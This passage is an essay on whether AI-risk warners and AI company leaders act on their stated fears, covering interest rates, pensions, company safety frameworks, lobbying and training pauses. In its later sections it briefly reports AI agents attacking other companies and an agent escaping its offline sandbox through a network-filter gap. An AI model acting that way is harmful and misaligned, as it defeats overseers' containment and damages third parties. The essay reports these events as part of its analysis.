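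Another critic argued that low interest rates don't reveal any opinion about AI, because bond traders aren't considering the probability of transformative AI, just as share traders hadn't priced in Covid before the market peaked on 20 February 2020. A believer also has better trades available, such as shares in companies that profit from AI. One commenter knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and bought such shares, because they gave some weight to futures in which property rights survive. These investors also liked cheap 30-year mortgages. The critic had taken one out in 2021, at 2.5%, and had made more from it than from all other income since, but said that AI was only a small part of the reason for taking it out. Plenty of people want a mortgage like that whatever they think about AI, so having one is weak evidence of belief, just as having a pension is weak evidence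 of disbelief.

Another reply is that people can be right about a catastrophe but wrong about its timing. Someone who bets on collapse by 2030 loses their money if the economy booms, even if the catastrophe comes in 2032. But the reply's main explanation for normal behaviour is social. There is a well-known plan for an ordinary life but none for a life that catastrophe will cut short, and a campaigner who has spent their retirement savings on travel and pleasure will struggle to persuade a government minister. This is probably true of many people, but it doesn't show that they believe their own warnings, because a campaigner who didn't would have the same reason to look respectable.

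### Does AI push rates up at all?

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, first circulated by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), is an academic version of the forum post, with the same central claim and new data. Long-term rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. That is 1.15 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022, and close to the rise his model predicts for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But Halperin thought the rise was probably due to monetary policy, with some contribution from companies borrowing to build data centres, and that markets still weren't expecting anything like 30% growth. Anyone who shorted long bonds at the end of 2022 and held the position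 has probably seen the bonds' price fall by about a fifth, but that doesn't show they were right about AI.

There is also evidence that news about AI moves rates the other way. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) examines American bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner than before.

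In the simplest model, this would mean that each release made investors expect slower growth in consumption, or cut their yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited plenty) by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the cuts would add up to nearly three points, which Andrews and Farboodi find surprisingly large. They also discuss the possibilities that the gains from AI go to rich people, who save more of their income, or that faster growth makes government debt look safer. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

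The economist Caleb Maresca has built a model in which the interest rate falls for a related reason. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate drops to nearly zero. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people who expect transformative AI have a reason to build up wealth before it arrives, but their competition for wealth pushes interest rates up. A person who expects transformative AI within ten years can therefore have good reason to save heavily, and the models differ on which way rates would move, so failing to short government bonds is very weak evidence that somebody doesn't mean what they say about AI.

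### Pensions, children and careers

Critics usually make the accusation more bluntly than the economists do. *No one truly believes in god or the Singularity* (2026), a blog post that doesn't use Yudkowsky's terms, says that none of the "AI End-Time Doomers" have changed their lives. The psychologist Paul Bloom describes a computer science professor who told a festival audience, to much laughter, that there was a 99% chance of AI wiping out humanity in ten years or so. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he saved for retirement or for his children's education. The professor avoided the question, and Bloom guessed that the professor's views made no difference to how he lived.

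With a 99% risk spread evenly over ten years, a loan would have to earn about 59% interest a year to break even, so ordinary long-term saving would be hard to reconcile with the professor's estimate. But Bloom never found out whether the professor was saving.

Some people who warn of AI risk have plainly changed what they do. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told The Atlantic that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around (Wong, 2025, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*). Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar answer, saying he expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw on retirement savings, if people are still here at all. A former MIRI employee wrote in 2026 that the institute offers its staff no retirement plan. By this account, people there first thought they wouldn't need savings even if things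 went well, and later came to expect that things wouldn't go well.

These cases refute the claim that nobody has changed anything. But they are ambiguous in the same way as the bond bet, because people might not save for retirement if they expect either abundance or extinction. Soares's stated reason resolves the ambiguity in his case, but only for someone who already trusts what he says.

Other people who worry about AI keep paying into pensions. In early 2024, a Londoner who organised events on AI policy wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum about several years of growing dread and doubts about whether a pension was a waste of money. An alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI share human aims) had told him in 2022 that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension. At one of the Londoner's events in 2023, guests stuck notes on a chart to show how likely they thought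 a catastrophe was, and how soon. The biggest cluster was at about a 25% chance in around twenty years, and the next biggest was at about 75% in around seven.

Two readers replied that they were still contributing to their pensions. An American explained that savers in the United States can often withdraw their own contributions to retirement accounts early, that the accounts have some protection in bankruptcy, and that many means tests ignore them. This makes paying in a sensible way for the American to hold money for the next few years, so it is little evidence of what the American expects over the next thirty. An Australian regretted every contribution after seeing what Google's Gemini 1.5 could do.

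Even a very high p(doom) leaves some financial decisions unchanged. Someone choosing between two retirement investments can ignore the futures in which everyone dies, because both investments are worthless there. Their p(doom) should instead affect how much they save in total, compared with what they spend now or give away. One couple sold their OpenAI shares in 2025 partly because they thought that if they were still alive to enjoy the money in 2040, the shares would probably have become worthless. The seller who described this also went to a protest against the AI race, played a lot of video games, and planted two avocado trees, which take about ten years to bear fruit. A critic who saw only the trees would underestimate how seriously the seller takes the risk.

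Having children is even harder to interpret, because people want children for reasons that expecting a disaster may not change. The seller had tried to have children in 2017 and was considering trying again, while estimating a roughly 99% chance of doom if one of the leading companies set AI to improve itself within a year.

A belief in AI risk should show most in a person's work, since that is where they might lower the risk. A doctoral student in machine learning told the Londoner in 2021 that he thought AI was going to kill him, and that nobody in his lab took the idea seriously. A year later he had left the programme and felt much better, but he still thought AI would probably kill him. Many of the best-known people who warn about AI have given their whole careers to it, which is much stronger evidence of belief than having no pension. But they are well known because they did so, and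 people who quietly agree with them but work in unrelated fields don't get interviewed. People may also choose a safety career for the salary and the respect of colleagues, and a job at a company that builds AI is even harder to interpret.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked AI researchers how they save, plan families or choose jobs. There are only anecdotes, some about researchers who act on the risk and some about researchers who don't.

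There is better evidence on people with medical reasons to expect an early death. Chow and colleagues cite research on Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that cuts life expectancy to around 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, when a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives, people saved more and spent more on education. So people do act on beliefs about how long they will live. But even in the Huntington's case, if the news led no one to finish college who otherwise wouldn't have, it changed the outcome for only three people in ten. The other seven would have done the same either way, which is no reason to think they doubted the test.

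### Feynman's bridges

If someone who warns of AI risk had emptied their pension, changed careers and shorted bonds, that would show that they believed their own warnings, but they could still be wrong about the risk.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who had worked on the atomic bomb, recalled sitting in a New York restaurant soon after the war and working out how far the damage from a Hiroshima-sized bomb would reach. When he saw people building a bridge or a new road, he thought they were crazy, because the work was useless. There is no reason to doubt that he believed this, since he felt it without having to remind himself, and he was better informed than almost anyone around him. Nearly forty years later, he said that the bridges had been useful all along and that he was glad other people had had the sense to go ahead.

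Feynman mistook a serious risk for a certainty, but the danger was real, since a nuclear war could have happened in those forty years and still could. If he had also stopped saving or refused to buy a house, his friends would have learned a lot about his state of mind, but nothing about how likely a nuclear war was.

### Despair as a team badge

Yudkowsky's idea of belief as attire suggests another doubt about people who warn of AI risk. They may be passionate, and may even make sacrifices, because the belief shows that they belong to their group. This doubt came up in an October 2023 argument about MIRI. MIRI had announced that Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, had replaced Soares as chief executive. Soares had written that morale was low, and a commenter asked why, if so, the change mostly confirmed existing arrangements. Bourgon replied that Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope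 in the research they had been most optimistic about, and that they "wear their despair on their sleeve", which had been rough on the organisation.

The commenter was surprised at the phrase. Someone else explained that it is an ordinary idiom for showing one's feelings, distinct from belief as attire, and that the two men showed despair because it reflected what they believed. The commenter still had doubts, because a "Team Optimism" had formed in opposition to what it saw as a "Team Despair", and people on teams may profess beliefs to show which side they are on. Another participant thought that some people had decided to be extremely blunt because optimists kept passing over the arguments, and that the teams formed only afterwards, if at all.

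The existence of two camps is poor evidence about whether Soares and Yudkowsky are sincere, because people who sincerely hold opposite views also form camps. MIRI's actions are better evidence. Bourgon said its leaders had found no promising new line of research, and the organisation then moved its effort towards persuading the public and governments, as people who had really given up on the research would. If they had professed despair only to show which side they were on, they could have carried on as before. There is more reason to suspect this motive in those who joined later, because they can adopt the pessimism of the people around them without having lost hope in any research of their own.

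The reader who applied the idea to Singularitarians in the comments under *Belief as Attire* had raised that possibility years earlier. Yudkowsky had asked there for a non-religious example, because readers who saw only religious ones might think atheists were safe. The reader gave cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope that future technology can revive them. One person might support it after looking at the evidence, and another because that is what Singularitarians believe.

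In the same thread, Hanson advised being less confident in any belief that makes one proud of one's group. A reader asked whether this applied even to trust in the scientific method. Another reader said yes, and offered to multiply their doubt by a thousand. A doubt of one in a billion would then become one in a million, which is still negligible. But if someone is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone, and is a little proud of the group that shares this belief, multiplying their 1% doubt by just ten would lower their confidence to 90%.

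## Do AI companies act on the risks they describe?

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies are still competing to build the most capable AI. These three have more influence over the risk than almost anyone, so a mismatch between their words and their conduct should be stronger evidence of what they believe than the same mismatch in a bus driver who fears AI but has no way to lower the risk.

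### What the leaders have said

AI company leaders' public estimates of the risk are vague. Altman told an interviewer in January 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", but gave no probability or date. In July 2025 Hassabis declined to give the podcaster Lex Fridman a p(doom) because a number would suggest more precision than he had, though he called the risk "non-zero" and probably not negligible. Amodei told an Axios conference in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He didn't say by when, or whether he meant extinction or something well short of it.

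One of Amodei's later warnings is easier to check, though he gave no probability for it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September, discusses the OpenAI agents that had attacked other companies that summer, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far short of extinction, but by September 2027 people should have a good idea whether AI agents are capable of such an attack.

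### Two suspicions

Critics say AI company leaders can't believe in the danger, because they keep building the thing they call dangerous. Critics also say the leaders talk about the danger because it helps business. Goedecke lists some versions of this second charge: the warnings are a campaign for regulation, self-promotion, or a way to raise share prices. Amodei himself mentions accusations of hype and of "regulatory capture", which here means getting governments to write rules that suit Anthropic.

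If the second charge is right, the leaders state a belief because their role calls for it, which is close to what Yudkowsky calls professing. The critics don't use his term, and some of them mean ordinary dishonesty. The difference matters a little, because someone who professes a belief, unlike a liar, may also be trying to convince themselves.

The history is evidence against the idea that executives invented the danger to sell shares. Goedecke points out that people were describing these fears in the 2000s, when there was hardly an AI industry to promote. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic. That doesn't show why he repeats the warning now. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reported on a warning that Amodei published in January. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*,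 noted that such essays always draw the complaint that Amodei is protecting his market position. Ojha rejected the complaint because Amodei seemed to feel a real obligation to describe what he sees coming, but this is only a reader's impression of an essay.

The warnings haven't deterred investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety had published a statement about the company's risk-taking, which more than a thousand people have now signed. The buyers may still have believed the danger was real, since even a high p(doom) gives nobody a reason to prefer one company's shares to another's.

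The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* applies the consistency test from the opposite direction, asking whether Anthropic buys too few computers for a company that expects AI to equal "a country of geniuses" within a few years. But a company that orders computers for a boom in 2027 could go bankrupt if the boom comes in 2028, so a cautious order is weak evidence that its leaders doubt their own timelines.

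### If we don't, someone worse will

The main reply to the first charge is that rivals would build advanced AI anyway, and that the world is safer if a careful company is among the leaders. According to Goedecke, many researchers hold a strong version of this view. They believe that the first company to build a superintelligent AI will be able to stop everyone else, and that whoever thinks they can build it safely therefore has a duty to get there first.

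A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrated the argument with numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds superintelligence and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic alone quits, the chance falls to 60%, so quitting alone is a bad choice even for someone with a p(doom) of 20%.

The case for joining the race is weaker if the company might lose. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, joining raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. But another strong competitor also makes everyone hurry. If that haste lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than seven percentage points, whichever company wins, the careful company has made things worse by joining. Every company can also think of itself as the careful one, and they can't all be right.

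Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. His answer is a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company pushes its rivals to copy it. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race to superintelligence, and that Amodei concedes a company can set a good example from second place. This seems to be the weakest part of Amodei's case, because if the example works nearly as well from just behind, there is less reason to risk being in front.

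A company can believe AI is dangerous and still build it because it thinks its rivals would be less careful. If that is its reason, it should also want laws that bind those rivals, since their carelessness is what keeps it in the race. It should spend heavily on safety, because otherwise it has no claim to be the careful one. And it should be willing to stop if the others would stop too.

### Wanting it soon anyway

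Another explanation is that people believe the risk is real but think it is worth taking. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety and is pessimistic about the companies' plans, argued that with a p(doom) below about 25%, someone who cares mostly about their own life may rationally want AI sooner, because it might let them live forever. He said some people had told him this was their motive, and he suspected others hide it because they know how selfish it sounds.

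The argument depends heavily on age. Suppose that AI built now has a 20% chance of killing everyone and otherwise ends ageing, and that waiting ten years would cut the risk to 10%. A 40-year-old has roughly a 3% chance of dying in those ten years, so waiting gives them an 87% chance (0.97 × 0.90) of a very long life, compared with 80% if nobody waits. A 75-year-old has perhaps a 40% chance of dying first, so waiting lowers their chance from 80% to 54%. They would want to hurry even if the delay removed the risk completely.

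Altman and Amodei are both in their early forties. On these figures, they would have a selfish reason to rush only if the risk would still be above about 17.5% after ten more years. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

Some people want AI to advance quickly for the sake of others. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, has put the chance that AI turns out bad for humans at 15%. He has also said that he won't endanger his family and the current generation for a small reduction in the long-term risk. People may find that view wrong, but someone who holds it does expect what they say they expect, so it isn't a case of belief in belief. A critic who called it that would be mistaken about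 what the person wants.

### Promises and exceptions

Several companies have published rules that specify which dangerous abilities in a model would require them to add safeguards. These rules make it easier to check whether a company acts on the risks it describes, because the company has said in advance what it would do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one such set of rules. On 7 August 2026, the company decided that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the company's newest models. The company's largest planned run was still on hold, as was much other work on Astra. New monitoring was using about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. On 1 September,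 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards.

To its credit, OpenAI therefore acted before it was sure that its own condition had been met. But its agents had just attacked another company, and any business would tighten its security after that, whatever its managers thought about extinction.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to hold back training if its safety measures couldn't keep up, but in February 2026 it stopped promising to do so unilaterally. According to *Time* magazine, the company reasoned that stopping would help nobody while competitors pressed ahead.

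The companies' earlier policies had already allowed for this argument. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

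The man with the invisible dragon has an excuse ready for every test because he knows how each one will turn out, and a company that writes a clause like this similarly expects to need a way out. But the company has published the clause before the event, and outsiders can partly observe the trigger. The clause also follows from the competition argument, so a sincere believer might well write it. OpenAI's version requires the company to confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own contribution to the danger small.

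The clause would look much more like an excuse if a company weakened its safeguards and only afterwards pointed to a rival, or if it treated almost any release by a rival as enough to meet the condition. A company could easily do either, because it decides for itself whether the condition is met. Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible is even harder to test, because he doesn't say what finding would convince him.

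### Laws and grades

A company that would like to be more careful but fears its competitors could support a law that binds them too. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI and Google opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, got many of them, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder California bill on transparency, and Amodei publicly opposed a federal attempt to stop states from regulating AI.

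His November essay goes further, proposing a federal law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he thinks the law should mostly set minimum standards, leaving states free to be stricter. Mowshowitz quotes him as also opposing any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. These proposals are hard to explain as an attempt to escape regulation, although a rich company can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one.

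In September 2026, OpenAI pledged to work for international rules on when AI development should slow or stop, although it had opposed California's SB 1047. A company can sincerely prefer a global rule to a Californian one, but a global rule is much less likely to come into force soon.

The best-known outside assessment of the companies is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. For the latest edition, published in July 2026, seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic came first in five of them, though the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements" (Krishan, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, 2026). The industry as a whole failed on existential safety, which covers threats to humanity's survival (Krishan, 2026; AFP, *Global AI industry falls short on safety,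 think tank warns*, 2026). A year earlier, no company had scored above a D in that area.

The institute isn't a neutral party, since it published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training large models. A failing grade for a company's plans also doesn't show that its leaders are insincere, because someone who honestly expects a catastrophe but doesn't know how to prevent it would fail too. The grades are a bigger problem for the competition argument, which holds only if the careful company is good enough at safety, as well as better than the others.

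### The pauses of autumn 2026

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be working offline found a gap in the company's network filters and reached the public internet. OpenAI had assumed in its written safety case for the run that this couldn't happen. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools. Work resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

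Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. The wider pause began after OpenAI had stopped the first run, so it lasted eleven days at most. The company had said that the pause would continue until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. Somebody who took the danger seriously would do this, but a manager who worried only about lawsuits might have done the same.

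Anthropic's delay is more informative in one way, because nothing had gone wrong. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

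Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model he used gives a slightly low figure. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, including most of the work that leads to more capable AI.

Only the six weeks, a rough measure of what the company gives up, bear directly on its sincerity. The three days measure what the world gains, and people can give up a lot for something that turns out not to work. Still, if research barely slows down, the company may be giving up less than six weeks suggests. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another thought that an employee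 would expose such a trick. Anthropic has also begun to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and those evaluators would be in a good position to find out.

Amodei announced a further experiment, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making better ones. He wants a law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimated the effects of both, and so did Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the same group's model. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

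| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60–90 days) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, which Anthropic hasn't promised. The figures are small by Amodei's own standard, since he wrote in September that an extra year or two could make a great difference. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström first thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50 km/h, but now thinks the proposal is closer to 85.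 Amodei can answer that Anthropic can't gain a year by itself without dropping out of the race. This repeats the competition argument, which explains why the steps are small but would explain even smaller steps equally well.

Amodei also changed his mind rather quickly. When OpenAI described its pause in August, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Less than a month later, Amodei wrote that everyone must slow down. His reasons were that AI research had sped up since the summer and that Hugging Face had been attacked, and Anthropic had known at least something about both in August. But an outside investigation of the attack came out on 26 August, so he may have learned only then how bad it was.

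On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Brockman proposed that all the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. They say in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they want to keep building smarter AI but would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

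The competition argument predicts that a company will offer to stop if the others stop. But this is the easiest of the predicted acts, because the company gives up nothing until the others agree. The proposal will be better evidence once OpenAI names a limit that one of its own planned models would exceed.

### Who is doing the believing?

People within OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree with one another about these risks. So far, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026. They warn that AI development could outrun human control, and ask the American government to support an international effort to make it possible to slow development deliberately. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, once declined to give an official probability for the company. He said that views within Anthropic ranged from very pessimistic to optimistic,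 but that people there broadly agreed the whole range should be taken seriously.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind told Dickens he would be shocked if even half of the safety staff he knew at AI companies weren't strongly motivated by reducing the risk. He thought it more reasonable to doubt senior leaders, whose incentives are messier. Investors may have no opinion on the risk.

Averaging these views doesn't produce a belief that a company could be said to hold. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss how a group that votes on each question separately can end up with a position that few of its members hold. Imagine an AI company with three directors. Anna thinks the risk is high and that the company is more careful than its rivals. Ben agrees about the risk but thinks the company is no more careful than its rivals. Carla thinks the risk is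 tiny but agrees with Anna that the company is more careful.

The board votes two to one that the risk is high, and two to one that the company is the careful one. These votes make the competition argument the board's official position. It also votes two to one to keep building, with Anna voting yes for safety and Carla for profit. The company's conduct fits its stated belief, but only Anna holds that belief and acts on it.

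Yudkowsky's test concerns what a person expects to experience, so it applies to Anna, Ben and Carla but not to the company. The consistency test can still apply to the company's policy, as long as the critic doesn't treat the result as showing what any individual believes. If Anna resigned and someone like Carla replaced her, the company might keep publishing the same warnings for years. A critic would then learn more from whether the new board kept the evaluators and the waiting period than from its statements about extinction.
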